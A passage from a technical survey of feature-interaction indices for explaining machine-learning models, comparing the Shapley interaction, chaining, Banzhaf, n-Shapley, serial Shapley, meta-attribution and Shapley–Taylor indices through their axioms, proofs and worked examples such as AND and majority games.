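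Adding symmetry makes the weights depend only on set sizes, which gives the cardinal-probabilistic indices. This class is narrower than the one that linearity, dummy and symmetry define, because it excludes negative weights and requires w(s,s) = 1. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) uses the cardinal-probabilistic class as the framework for its estimation method.

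The class contains a third index that extends the Shapley value. *The chaining interaction index among players in cooperative games* (Marichal and Roubens, 1999) adds the features one at a time in a random order. The chaining index is the expected derivative of S when its last member arrives, with the outside features already present as the context. When S is a subset of T, its derivative in the AND of T is 1 if the last member of T to arrive belongs to S and 0 otherwise, so the index is s/t. Single features keep their Shapley values, but a pair in the AND of three features gets 2/3, whereas the recursive axiom would give it 1/2. Agreeing with the Shapley value on single features therefore does not by itself imply the recursive axiom.

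Four further axioms separate the three indices. Two of them concern single features: the older efficiency axiom and 2-efficiency. The other two concern a partnership P:

- Reduced-partnership consistency: I_P(v) = I_[P](v_[P]). The partnership scores the same as the single feature that results from merging it.
- Partnership allocation: I_P(v) = α I_i(v) for every member i of P, where the number α depends only on the size of P.

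The consistency and partnership allocation axioms can both be written as conditions on the shares w(s,t), because any non-empty subset S of T is a partnership in the AND of T. Merging S leaves an AND of t − s + 1 features, so consistency requires w(s,t) = w(1, t−s+1), the same equation that recursion produced. Partnership allocation requires w(s,t) = α w(1,t). Setting t = s gives 1 = α w(1,s), so w(s,t) = w(1,t)/w(1,s).

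| Axiom for single features | Axiom for partnerships | Share w(s,t) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Reduced-partnership consistency | 1/(t − s + 1) | Shapley |
| Efficiency | Partnership allocation | s/t | Chaining |
| 2-efficiency | Reduced-partnership consistency | 1/2^(t−s) | Banzhaf |
| 2-efficiency | Partnership allocation | 1/2^(t−s) | Banzhaf |

Fujimoto and colleagues also give every index in the symmetric class an integral form. Each set size s has exactly one probability distribution over x, and the score of S is the derivative of the multilinear extension on the diagonal, averaged over that distribution. The Shapley index uses the uniform distribution for every s, and the Banzhaf index puts all the probability on x = 1/2. For the chaining index, the probability of a value up to x is x^s. This is the distribution of the largest of s random numbers between 0 and 1, so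 it describes when the last member of S arrives if features arrive at random times in that interval. For a pair in the majority game, this distribution gives more weight to the larger contexts, where the two features replace each other, and the score is −1/3 instead of zero.

Within this class, the recursive axiom is equivalent to using the same distribution over x for sets of every size, because it makes w(s,t) depend only on t − s. An index that violates the axiom, such as the chaining index, weights contexts differently for pairs than for single features.

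### Is the recursive axiom natural?

Tsai and colleagues object that the recursive axiom is much less natural than the original Shapley axioms and only secures uniqueness, which may mean giving up other properties. On their conference poster, they write that the axiom has "almost no physical meaning".

The claim about meaning is hard to accept for pairs. The axiom measures how much feature j changes the score of feature i. Someone with software for Shapley values could measure this directly by computing the score of i with j fixed at its actual value, computing it again with j removed, and comparing the two. This applies the definition of the discrete derivative to scores instead of outputs. Tsai and colleagues themselves offer a similar informal reading, in which the axiom describes how the presence or absence of j influences the share of a set. For a triple, the axiom describes how one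 feature changes the interaction of the other two, which is harder to picture but follows the same pattern.

The complaint about uniqueness is better founded, since the recursive axiom does extend the uniqueness of single-feature scores to larger sets. But the axiom does more than that. Fujimoto and colleagues show that it is equivalent to reduced-partnership consistency under linearity, symmetry and the dummy partnership axiom. Consider a model that outputs 1 only if it has an applicant's full date of birth and income, with the date stored in three columns for day, month and year. The three columns are a partnership. Under consistency, the set of three scores 1/2, the same as the date's Shapley value if it were stored in one column, so merging the columns would not change the explanation of the date's role. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) likewise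 treats a game and its reduced version as equivalent when the merged players form a partnership.

The chaining index gives the three date columns 3/4. Given efficiency, the factor α in the partnership allocation axiom equals the number of members, so a partnership's score is the sum of its members' Shapley values, here 3 × 1/4. This is reasonable if each column counts as a separate participant. The choice between the two axioms therefore depends on whether features that act only together count as one feature or several, and people can have reasons for either answer before they know which index it leads to.

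The partnership axioms motivate the Shapley interaction index better than the recursive axiom does, but they are no weaker. Recursion and consistency are equivalent in this setting, so an objection to the scores that recursion produces applies equally to consistency. Both conditions also compare games with different numbers of features, which Shapley's four axioms do not. Someone who wants an explanation of one fixed set of features may see no reason to accept such comparisons.

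Tsai and colleagues also want scores to depend on ℓ, the largest size of set in the explanation. The Shapley interaction index does not, so a pair gets the same score whether the explanation stops at pairs or includes triples. This keeps scores stable, but it also prevents the index from adjusting the scores of smaller sets when larger sets have none.

The remaining objection is that the index does not satisfy completeness. Grabisch and Roubens held that interaction is meaningful only for two or more players, and they set a single player's score to its value. They meant their index to explain why a player's value is large or small, and did not require values and interactions to add up to the output.

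## Why the recursive axiom and completeness conflict

No index that gives single features their Shapley values can satisfy both completeness and the recursive axiom, so Grabisch and Roubens could not have added completeness to their axioms. The AND of two features is enough to prove this. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. Under the recursive axiom, the pair's score is feature 1's score when feature 2 is always present minus its score when feature 2 is always absent. Feature 1 scores 1 in the first case, because it switches the output from 0 to 1, and 0 in the second, because the output stays at 0. The pair therefore scores 1 − 0 = 1, and the three scores sum to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2, but completeness requires a sum of 1.

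The same thing happens with "not good". The Shapley values are −0.65 and 0.15 and the pair's score is −1.1. These add up to −1.6, but the model scores the phrase at −0.5.

The general reason, given by Tsai and colleagues, is that the Shapley values already sum to v(N) − v(∅), so completeness would require the scores of all larger sets to sum to zero. They do in some games, such as the majority game with ℓ = 2, where the Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero and the six scores sum to 1 as required. But completeness has to hold in every game, so one counterexample refutes it.

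The proof assumes completeness with ℓ at least 2, the recursive axiom, and Shapley values as the scores of single features. Dropping any one of these premises removes the contradiction, but the indices that remain are very different depending on which one is dropped.

### Keeping the Shapley values

Without completeness, the other two premises lead to the Shapley interaction index, whose total can be far from the change in output. In the AND of t features, each pair scores 1/(t − 1), so the t(t − 1)/2 pairs alone sum to t/2, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out. The single features add another 1. Scoring larger sets increases the excess. Over all non-empty sets, the total is (2^(t+1) − 2)/(t + 1), which is 186 for ten features. In Dhamdhere and colleagues' plot for majority games, the sum over all sets diverges and alternates in sign as the number of features grows, although the output always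 rises from 0 to 1.

The complaint that these scores are inflated is fair if they are meant to be parts of the output. But in the AND of t features, 1/(t − 1) also correctly measures how much one feature's Shapley value rises when a second feature goes from always absent to always present.

If we drop recursion but keep completeness and the Shapley values for single features, the scores of larger sets must sum to zero in every game. With ℓ = 2, symmetry gives all pairs inside T the same score in the AND of T, and the dummy axiom gives every other pair zero. Since the scores sum to zero, every pair must score zero, and linearity extends this to all games, so the index would never show an interaction.

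Raising the order of explanation, ℓ, helps only a little. With ℓ = 3, an index could give the triple in the AND of three features a score of 1 and each pair −1/3, so that these scores sum to zero. But in the AND of two features, the pair is the only set larger than a single feature, so no other score can cancel its score, and the pair in "not good" would score zero at any ℓ.

So completeness conflicts with Shapley values for single features whenever the pair in the AND of two features has a nonzero score. The recursive axiom requires a nonzero score, but so do other conditions, including exactness and the dummy partnership axiom of Fujimoto and colleagues, which gives this pair a score of 1. The chaining index violates the recursive axiom, but it fails completeness for the same reason as the Shapley interaction index.

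Dhamdhere and colleagues describe their main axiomatic contribution as replacing the recursive axiom with completeness, and Fumagalli and colleagues likewise note that later complete indices omit recursion. Neither description mentions that a complete index also cannot use Shapley values as the scores of single features if it is to report any interactions.

### A complete and recursive index for pairs

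The remaining option is to keep completeness and recursion and let the single-feature scores be whatever these two axioms require. Linearity, dummy and symmetry still apply, so the index is a table of shares w(s,t). For ℓ = 2, recursion and completeness become

w(2,t) = w(1, t − 1)

t · w(1,t) + [t(t − 1)/2] · w(2,t) = 1.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives each single-feature share from the one before:

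w(1,t) = 1/t − [(t − 1)/2] · w(1, t − 1), starting from w(1,1) = 1.

For t = 2 this is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, for t = 3 it is 1/3 − 0 = 1/3, and for t = 4 it is 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. The next table continues the calculation. As a check against completeness, the last two columns sum to 1 in every row.

| Features in the AND | Each single | Each pair | All singles together | All pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
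| 1 | 1 | none | 1 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | 7/10 | −1/4 | 7/2 | −5/2 |
| 6 | −19/12 | 7/10 | −19/2 | 21/2 |

The equations determine every share, so there is at most one such index. It exists because any table of shares gives an index that satisfies linearity, dummy and symmetry, and the table determined by these equations also satisfies completeness and recursion on every AND and therefore, by linearity, in every game. The argument assumes that completeness holds for games of every size, because recursion compares games with n and n − 1 features. Under this assumption, the shares do not depend on n.

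The majority game provides a separate check. Its pairs have coefficient 1 and its triple has −2, so each single feature scores −2 · 1/3 = −2/3 and each pair scores 1 − 2 · 0 = 1. The six scores sum to −2 + 3 = 1. To check recursion, take features 1 and 2. If feature 2 is always absent, the game is the AND of features 1 and 3, where feature 1 scores 0. If feature 2 is always present, the game is their OR, where feature 1's own coefficient is 1 and it receives nothing from the pair's coefficient, so it scores 1. The difference is 1, which equals the score of the pair {1, 2}.

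The index is consistent, then, but it is a poor explanation. In the AND of three features, every pair scores zero and each single feature scores 1/3. The additive game in which each feature contributes 1/3 gets the same six scores. Pairs are included to show joint effects, yet the index would not distinguish a game that consists only of a joint effect from one that has none.

The problem comes from how the index weights contexts. With three features, the shares w(2,2) = 1 and w(2,3) = 0 put all the weight for a pair on the empty context. The pair's score is then just its Möbius coefficient and does not depend on what the two features do when the third is present. The single-feature scores have to compensate, with weights of 4/3 on the empty context, −1/3 on each context with one other feature, and 1/3 on the context with both. A feature therefore loses score for raising the output when exactly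 one other feature is present. In the majority game, a feature changes the output only in this situation, so each feature scores −2/3.

For larger sets the shares also grow without bound. Each step multiplies the previous share by −(t − 1)/2 and adds 1/t. The sign soon alternates at every step, and for large t the size of w(1,t) is close to

0.43 · (t − 1)! / 2^(t−1).

For t = 10, each single feature's share is −306.4, so the ten singles sum to −3,064, and the 45 pairs sum to 3,065. For a 15-word review, w(1,15) is about 2.3 million. A coefficient of one millionth on the set of all 15 words, which could come from rounding alone, would add about 2.3 to every word's score and subtract about 0.33 from every pair's. These amounts almost cancel, so completeness would still hold, but a reader could learn nothing from the individual scores.

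### Scoring sets of every size

The same two axioms behave very differently if every set gets a score. With ℓ = n, the completeness equation for the AND of T includes the score of T itself. Recursion gives this score as w(t,t) = w(1,1) = 1, which already accounts for the whole output. The scores of the proper subsets must therefore sum to zero:

t · w(1,t) + (t choose 2) · w(1, t − 1) + … + (t choose t − 1) · w(1,2) = 0.

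For t = 2 the equation is 2 · w(1,2) = 0, so w(1,2) = 0. For t = 3 it is 3 · w(1,3) + 3 · w(1,2) = 0, so w(1,3) is also zero, and the same step gives w(1,t) = 0 for every larger t. Since w(s,t) = w(1, t − s + 1), a set receives 1 if it is the whole of T and 0 otherwise. These shares give the Möbius coefficients, which are therefore the only complete and recursive index at full order.

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves that the coefficients, which it calls Harsanyi dividends, satisfy completeness, recursion, linearity, dummy and symmetry. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) lists the same properties as evidence that the dividends are a trustworthy measure of interaction. This evidence applies only when the explanation contains every set. A 15-word review has 32,767 non-empty sets of words, of which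 120 are single words or pairs. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) write in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* that researchers turned to indices of limited order because of this exponential number of terms.

If ℓ is smaller than n, the calculation above still holds for every t up to ℓ, so a complete and recursive index is exact for games of order at most ℓ. At t = ℓ + 1, however, T is too large to have its own score. Recursion still makes the score zero for every subset of T with two or more members, since their shares equal the single-feature shares w(1,2) to w(1,ℓ), which are all zero. Completeness then requires the entire output to go to the single features, 1/(ℓ + 1) each. An explanation with triples would present the AND of four features as four separate contributions of 1/4, just as an explanation with pairs does for the AND of three.

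Completeness and recursion contradict each other only when single features must have their Shapley values, and then they do so at every ℓ from 2 to n. Without that requirement, exactly one index satisfies both axioms, but the limit on set size makes it move large joint effects into the scores of single features.

### Dividing a total and measuring a change

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output. The recursive axiom defines a pair's score as the change in one feature's score when the other is present rather than absent, and there is no general reason for such changes to add up to the output. In the AND of two features, the Shapley values already add up to the output of 1, and the pair's score of 1 measures how much either feature's score depends on the other's presence.

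The two axioms also come from different settings. In a cooperative game, the players receive the proceeds. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* points out that it would make no sense there to pay players i and j individually and then pay another part to the coalition {i, j}. In machine learning, a set of features can reasonably receive part of the total, because the direct effect of one feature and the joint effect of two can be separate parts of a model's output.

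The index of Grabisch and Roubens meets the older efficiency axiom, the only efficiency axiom they stated. *InstaSHAP* (2025) nevertheless describes the index as an extension of the Shapley value obtained mainly by removing the efficiency axiom.

However, some scores both measure influence and add up to the total, including those of Baniecki and colleagues. They treat the attribution of feature i as a game among the other features and measure feature j's influence on it as the Shapley value of j in that game. In the AND of two features, the attribution of feature 1 is 1/2 when feature 2 is available and 0 when it is masked, so feature 2 has an influence of 1/2 on feature 1, and feature 1 has the same influence on feature 2. Neither feature has an effect on its own, and the two influences sum to 1.

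The recursive axiom gives the pair 1 for a single comparison of this kind. When the axiom makes feature 2 always present, feature 2 becomes part of the background and receives no credit, so feature 1 receives credit for the whole output. Baniecki and colleagues instead keep feature 2 as a player that receives its half. The excess in the two-feature proof arises because feature 2 is a player in the single-feature scores but part of the background in the pair's score.

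A small change in the wording of the recursive axiom avoids the contradiction. Tsai and colleagues use the index's own single-feature scores on both sides of the comparison. Dhamdhere and colleagues, in a footnote, instead define a pair's score as a difference between two Shapley values. Read literally, this definition fixes the pair scores but does not require single-feature scores to be Shapley values. For the AND of two features, the pair scores 1, and completeness holds if each single feature scores 0.

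## Complete indices built from lower-order or repeated attributions

One way to make the Shapley interaction index complete is to correct its single-feature scores. Scott Lundberg and colleagues proposed such a correction in 2020, for explaining tree-based models. Each pair keeps its score I_{i,j} from the Shapley interaction index, and each single feature loses half the score of every pair that contains it:

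score of i = Shapley value of i − ½ · the sum of I_{i,j} over all other features j

The results are called SHAP interaction values. They are complete because half of each pair's value is subtracted from each member's Shapley value, so adding the pair's value leaves the total unchanged. For "not good", subtracting half of the pair's −1.1 from each of the Shapley values, −0.65 and 0.15, gives −0.1 and 0.7, the scores the model assigns to the words on their own.

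In the AND of t features, each feature belongs to t − 1 pairs that score 1/(t − 1) each, so it loses 1/2 in total and its own score is 1/t − 1/2. With three features, each single feature scores −1/6 and each pair 1/2, the same as under Faith-Shap. The two indices first differ at four features, where a pair scores 1/3 here and 3/10 under Faith-Shap. With ten features, the pair scores are as inflated as before, with the 45 pairs summing to 5, and the ten single features offset the excess by summing to −4.

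### From pairs to larger sets

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extend the correction to sets of any size and call the results n-Shapley values, where n is the order of explanation (ℓ here). Fumagalli and colleagues call them n-SII, and k-SII is also common.

The construction starts from the Shapley values and raises the order by one at a time. At order ℓ, every set of ℓ features gets its score from the Shapley interaction index. A smaller set S keeps its score from order ℓ − 1, plus a correction:

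B_(ℓ−s) · the sum of I_R over all sets R of ℓ features that contain S

The coefficients B depend only on the difference in size between a set and its subset, and completeness determines their values. When a set R of ℓ features is added to the explanation, it contributes I_R to the total through its own score and B_(ℓ−s) times I_R through each smaller subset of size s. Completeness requires these contributions to sum to zero. For a pair, 1 + 2B₁ = 0, so B₁ = −1/2, which is Lundberg and colleagues' correction. For a triple, which contains three pairs and three single features, 1 + 3B₁ + 3B₂ = 0, so B₂ = 1/6. Each new order adds one unknown coefficient, and the solutions are the Bernoulli numbers, which continue with 0, −1/30, 0 and 1/42.

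The AND of four features shows how the scores move as the order rises.

| Order ℓ | Each single | Each pair | Each triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | none | none | none |
| 2 | −1/4 | 1/3 | none | none |
| 3 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | none |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scores in each row, counted once per set, sum to 1. But for the same model, a pair scores 1/3 when the explanation stops at pairs and −1/6 when it includes triples. The Shapley interaction index gives the pair 1/3 in both cases. Only the scores of the largest sets in an n-Shapley explanation keep their original meaning as differences between Shapley values.

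In general, the share of an s-element subset in the AND of t features is

w(s,t) = the sum, for k from 0 to the smaller of ℓ − s and t − s, of (t − s choose k) · B_k / (t − s − k + 1).

Bordt and von Luxburg's printed theorem has ℓ − s instead of t − s in the binomial coefficient. For the AND of three features at order 2, that version would give each single feature 1/12, which breaks completeness. Their derivation leads to the formula above, which gives −1/6.

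When t is at most ℓ, the defining equation of the Bernoulli numbers makes this sum 1 for s = t and 0 for every smaller s. The n-Shapley values are therefore exact for games of order at most ℓ, and at ℓ = n they equal the Möbius coefficients.

Computing the scores from all 2ⁿ values of v is feasible only when there are few features, so larger problems require sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that their sampling method preserves completeness for n-Shapley values, so the estimated scores add up to the correct total even though individual scores contain sampling error. Their method does not have this property for Faith-Shap.

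### Recovering generalized additive models

A generalized additive model of order ℓ is a sum of functions that each use at most ℓ features, and people can read it without a separate explanation. A house-price model of order 2, for instance, might add a curve for floor area, a curve for age, and a surface for area and location together. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model has this form, its n-Shapley values of order ℓ recover the functions in the sum, and that Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap return the same functions.

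The proof shows that every Möbius coefficient of a set larger than ℓ is zero. If a set S has more than ℓ features, each of the model's functions omits some feature i in S. Adding i to a context does not change that function's average, so the function's alternating sum for S is zero. All three indices are exact, so they must then agree.

The cancellation works if the value function v averages the output over absent features drawn independently of the known ones. If v instead uses the average prediction given the known values, the cancellation requires the features to be independent. Bordt and von Luxburg give a counterexample with the model x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, and two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Knowing x₁ changes the expected value of x₂ to ρx₁, so the coefficients are (1 + ρ)x₁, (1 + ρ)x₂ and, for the pair, −ρ(x₁ + x₂). With ρ =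 0.5 and both features equal to 1, each feature scores 1.5 and the pair scores −1.

A model can usually be written as a sum of such functions in many ways. The theorem recovers the one defined by the Möbius coefficients of v, which may differ from the one the model's builder wrote down. The n-Shapley values move towards the Möbius decomposition in steps as the order n rises. The Shapley value of a person's age, for example, depends on all the person's other features, because it includes part of every joint effect that involves age. Bordt and von Luxburg plotted the score of age against age for a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts income from ten features. The points scatter widely at order 1 and move closer to a single curve as the order rises, and at order 10 the score depends on age alone.

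Estimating high-order interactions requires very precise values of v. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, whose only nonzero coefficient belongs to a single set of k features. They estimated each value of v using 100 to 1,000,000 samples. For k = 3, the estimates became precise with enough samples. For k = 7, they could reliably detect the interaction but not measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples. Too few samples also produced false effects in smaller sets, so a complete explanation can report interactions that come from sampling noise.

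### Applying the Shapley value twice

Another way to reach completeness is to apply an attribution method to its own output. Integrated Hessians, a method for models with continuous inputs, does this with gradients, and the serial Shapley value does it with Shapley values. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the serial value is identical to what the game theorists Kjell Hausken and Matthias Mohr published in 2001 as the value of one player to another.

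For each feature i, let g_i(S) be the Shapley value of i when only the features in S are available. The function g_i is itself a game, because it assigns a number to every set of features and is zero whenever i is missing. The Shapley value of feature j in g_i is the part of i's attribution that belongs to j. These values form an n-by-n table. Entry (i, i) is the score of the single feature i, and the sum of entries (i, j) and (j, i) is the score of the pair.

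In the AND of T, feature i has a Shapley value of 1/t when all of T is available and 0 otherwise, so g_i is 1/t times the AND of T. Applying the Shapley value again divides this 1/t equally among the t members. Every entry for two members of T is therefore 1/t², which gives

w(1,t) = 1/t² and w(2,t) = 2/t².

The table has t² nonzero entries of 1/t² each, so they sum to 1 and the index is complete. But for the AND of two features, where neither has any effect alone, the index gives 1/4 to each feature and 1/2 to the pair, so half of a pure interaction is attributed to single features. For "not good", the serial value gives −0.375 to "not", 0.425 to "good" and −0.55 to the pair, half of the actual joint effect.

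The shares match the probabilities of outcomes when two features are drawn at random from T, with replacement. The chance of drawing feature i twice is 1/t², and the chance of drawing i and j in either order is 2/t². Applying the Shapley value a third time corresponds to a third draw and gives scores to triples. In the AND of two features, each single feature then scores 1/8 and the pair scores 3/4. The share going to single features shrinks with each repetition but never reaches zero.

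According to Baniecki and colleagues, the leak occurs because the outer Shapley value also removes feature i. When i is removed, its attribution drops to zero, and part of this drop counts as i's effect on its own attribution, even if that attribution came entirely from a joint effect. Their meta-attributions avoid this by keeping i present, so the score of i alone is its attribution when all other features are masked.

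In the AND of t features, with t at least 2, keeping i present makes g_i equal to 1/t times the AND of the other t − 1 features. Each of those features gets 1/(t(t − 1)), and feature i gets zero. Adding both directions gives each pair 2/(t(t − 1)), the probability of drawing that pair from the t features without replacement. Baniecki and colleagues call the directed scores Meta-Shapley values and prove that their sums for each pair are the pair scores of the Shapley–Taylor index at order 2. The two directed scores for a pair are always equal here, so direction adds no information when the underlying attribution is the Shapley value, though it can when the attribution comes from gradients.

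### Hierarchical efficiency

Baniecki and colleagues judge interaction scores by a condition they call hierarchical efficiency. Write φ(j→i) for the influence of feature j on the attribution φ_i of feature i. The condition requires

φ_i = φ(i→i) + the sum of φ(j→i) over all other features j.

An explanation can then start with one number per feature and break down any number the reader wants to examine. Baniecki and colleagues prove that meta-attributions satisfy the condition for any attribution method they start from. The serial Shapley value satisfies it for Shapley values, and integrated Hessians satisfy it for integrated gradients, another attribution method. At order 2, n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap satisfy it for Shapley values if each feature in a pair receives half of the pair's score.

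For these last three indices, the result follows from completeness alone. In the AND of t features, hierarchical efficiency with equal halves requires

w(1,t) + (t − 1) · w(2,t)/2 = 1/t.

Multiplying both sides by t gives the completeness equation for ℓ = 2. Any complete index of order 2 that satisfies linearity, dummy and symmetry is therefore hierarchically efficient with respect to the Shapley value. This includes the complete and recursive index for pairs, which gives each single feature −306.4 in the AND of ten. So the condition leaves all n − 1 free choices at order 2 open.

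The same calculation works at higher orders if each set's score is split equally among its members. Bordt and von Luxburg use this to draw n-Shapley values as a stacked bar for each feature, with one segment per set size. The signed segments sum to the feature's Shapley value. The chart shows how much of a feature's attribution comes from joint effects, but generally not which other features are involved.

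Hierarchical efficiency is a stronger requirement for other attribution methods, and it does not imply completeness. Baniecki and colleagues use the model x₁ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of zero, which outputs 5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Multiplying each input by its gradient, a common quick attribution method, gives feature 1 a score of 5 and feature 2 a score of 8. The meta-attributions split feature 1's score into 1 for feature 1 alone and 4 for the influence of feature 2, and assign all of feature 2's score to the influence of feature 1. They sum to each feature's score, but their total is 13, while the model's output is 5.

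### Experiments with meta-attributions

In their main benchmark, Baniecki and colleagues test explanations of models such as CLIP, which score how well a text matches an image. They arranged four photographs of different objects in a grid and paired it with a text that named one to four of the objects. An explanation scores well if it places the interaction between a word and the image on the photograph of the object the word names. They used ten combinations of objects with 50 images each, and a random explanation would score 0.25.

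With all four objects named, three first-order methods for CLIP scored 0.25 each, and their meta-attributions scored between 0.84 and 0.90. First-order methods are a weak baseline here because they produce one map for the whole text and cannot assign different photographs to different words. Two existing methods for second-order effects, which are stronger baselines, scored 0.79 and 0.86. On the larger model MetaCLIP-2, the best meta-attribution and the best existing method tied at 0.86.

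Baniecki and colleagues wrote 21 prompts for Google's Gemma 3 language models, marked pairs of interacting words such as "not" and "bad", and checked how highly each method ranked those pairs. Their first-order baseline scores a pair by adding the two words' signed attributions, so a pair with opposite attributions ranks low by design. They describe this part as a qualitative showcase and say a rigorous comparison would need further measurements.

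A third experiment used attention maps from the image generator FLUX.1 to locate objects in pictures. When the pictures contained several objects, averaging a concept's map over subsets of the other concepts raised pixel accuracy from 0.612 to 0.803 on the Pascal VOC dataset and from 0.572 to 0.706 on MS COCO. This average treats the target concept as a player that can be absent, so it has the same form as the serial Shapley value's single-feature scores, which cause the leak elsewhere. It may work here because the task is to find one concept reliably and doesn't require separating joint effects from individual ones.

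None of these benchmarks compares the serial Shapley value with the Meta-Shapley value. The argument that the leak is a flaw is based on worked examples, where the correct separation is known.

### Scores for the majority game

The majority game has coefficients of 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple. At order 2, a single feature has an n-Shapley score of −2 · (−1/6) = 1/3, and each pair keeps its Shapley interaction index of 0. Under the serial value, a single feature receives 1/4 from each of its two pairs and −2/9 from the triple, for a total of 5/18, and a pair scores 1/2 − 4/9 = 1/18. The table also includes the other three games that give every feature a Shapley value of 1/3.

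| Game | n-Shapley: each single, each pair | Serial: each single, each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |
| OR | 5/6, −1/2 | 11/18, −5/18 |
| Majority | 1/3, 0 | 5/18, 1/18 |
| AND | −1/6, 1/2 | 1/9, 2/9 |

The n-Shapley values are the same for the majority game and the additive one. The serial value weights the pair's joint effects of 1 and −1 by 5/18 and 4/18, which gives the pair a score of 1/18. This score differs from zero because of how the serial value happens to weight contexts, and it hardly describes the pair better than zero does.

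At order 2, the n-Shapley values keep the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index, but their single-feature scores are no longer Shapley values and can be negative even when adding features never lowers the output, as in the AND of three features. The serial value's single-feature scores cannot be negative in such cases, because each is an average of the feature's Shapley values in smaller games, and those values cannot be negative either.

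The tradeoff is that the serial value is not exact. Its scores for the AND of two features imply an output of 1/4 when only one feature is present, but the actual output is 0. It would also misreport a generalized additive model with pairs, even though the explanation can include every term. This defect is more serious than the odd single-feature scores of n-Shapley values, which arise only when a model contains interactions larger than ℓ and disappear when the order is raised. The serial value misplaces part of every interaction at any order.

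## The interaction distribution axiom and the Shapley–Taylor index

Every complete index has to place the joint effects of more than ℓ features somewhere among the smaller sets. For the n-Shapley values, a correction formula determines where they go. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose the placement directly, by adding an axiom about ANDs to linearity, dummy, symmetry and completeness. They call it the interaction distribution axiom:

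If v is a constant times the AND of T, then I_S(v) = 0 for every proper subset S of T with fewer than ℓ members.

The axiom keeps the joint effects of larger sets out of the scores of sets with fewer than ℓ features. With ℓ = 2, for example, single features score zero in every AND of two or more features. Sets of exactly ℓ features are exempt because completeness requires some scores to include the larger sets' effects.

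The axiom concerns proper subsets S of T, but Tsai and colleagues restate it with the condition that S is not a subset of T. Any such S contains a feature outside T. That feature is a dummy, so the dummy axiom already gives S a score of zero and the restated axiom would add nothing. The condition must be a misprint. In their comparison table, only the Shapley–Taylor index satisfies the axiom, but under the printed condition Faith-Shap would satisfy it too. Fumagalli and colleagues restate the axiom with the proper-subset condition.

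### The proof of uniqueness

For the AND of the t features in a set T, any set with a member outside T scores zero by the dummy axiom, so only subsets of T can have nonzero scores.

If t is smaller than ℓ, the interaction distribution axiom gives zero to every proper subset of T, and completeness then gives T itself a score of 1. If t is at least ℓ, the axiom gives zero to every subset with fewer than ℓ members. The only sets left are the (t choose ℓ) subsets of size ℓ. Symmetry makes their scores equal and completeness makes them sum to 1, so each one scores

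w(ℓ,t) = 1/(t choose ℓ).

Linearity extends these scores to every value function:

I_S(v) = a(S) if S has fewer than ℓ members

I_S(v) = the sum of a(T)/(t choose ℓ) over all sets T that contain S, if S has exactly ℓ members.

This is the Shapley–Taylor index. It exists because a table with these shares satisfies completeness and the new axiom. When ℓ = 1, the formula gives the Shapley value.

For ANDs of at most ℓ features, the axiom amounts to exactness, which n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap also satisfy. *Distributing Synergy Functions* defends this part: if a function consists only of the joint effect of one set, no other set should receive a score. For ANDs of more than ℓ features, the set that produces the effect has no score of its own, so this argument doesn't determine which smaller sets should receive the value. The axiom gives all of it to the sets of size ℓ, which settles the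 (ℓ − 1)(n − ℓ) choices that exactness leaves open.

In the conference version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues call the zero for single features an "explicit choice" and acknowledge that other complete assignments exist. They mention applying the Shapley value twice, which they say gives single features and pairs equal shares. This is correct if the two directions of a pair count separately, since each entry in the serial table is 1/t². They leave open which axiom would lead to that assignment.

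### A random order of features

Dhamdhere and colleagues define the index through random orders of all n features, as Shapley did for single features. A set S with fewer than ℓ members gets its discrete derivative in the empty context, whatever the order. A set S with exactly ℓ members gets its derivative in the context of the features that come before all members of S. The index of S is the average of these values over all n! orders.

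In the AND of T, the derivative of S is 1 only if S is a subset of T and all the other members of T come before S, which means S consists of the last ℓ members of T to arrive. Every order has exactly one such set, and each of the (t choose ℓ) ℓ-member subsets of T is equally likely to be it, so the average over orders is 1/(t choose ℓ), as in the proof.

Exactly one set receives the 1 in each order, so completeness holds for each order separately. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* points out that averaging over any other distribution of orders would therefore also preserve completeness, and that one could use this to favour orders in which some features come early. Unequal probabilities would generally break symmetry. The same work leaves open whether every probabilistic index that satisfies completeness and the interaction distribution axiom can be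 written as such an average.

The closed formula follows from counting orders. Suppose that the features before the first member of S are exactly those in C. There are c! ways to arrange C, ℓ choices for the member of S that comes next, and (n − c − 1)! ways to arrange everything after it. Dividing by n! gives the probability of the context C, so for sets of size ℓ

I_S(v) is the sum of [ℓ · c! (n − c − 1)! / n!] · Δ_S v(C) over all sets C disjoint from S.

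These weights favour small contexts. For pairs, the contexts with c features have a total weight of 2(n − c − 1)/(n(n − 1)), which decreases linearly in c. With ten features, the empty context has weight 1/5 and the context with all eight other features has weight 1/45, while the Shapley interaction index gives each of the nine context sizes weight 1/9. The Shapley interaction index treats S as a single block in the random order and uses the features that come before it. Shapley–Taylor uses the features before the first member of S, and the chaining index uses the features outside S that come before its last member.

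### The Taylor series

The second half of the index's name comes from a Taylor series of the multilinear extension. Let every feature be present with the same probability x, and write g(x) for the expected value of v. Then g(x) is the sum of a(T)xᵗ over all sets T, with g(0) = v(∅) and g(1) = v(N). Expanding g around x = 0 up to order ℓ − 1 gives

v(N) − v(∅) = g′(0) + g″(0)/2! + … + g^(ℓ−1)(0)/(ℓ − 1)! + R

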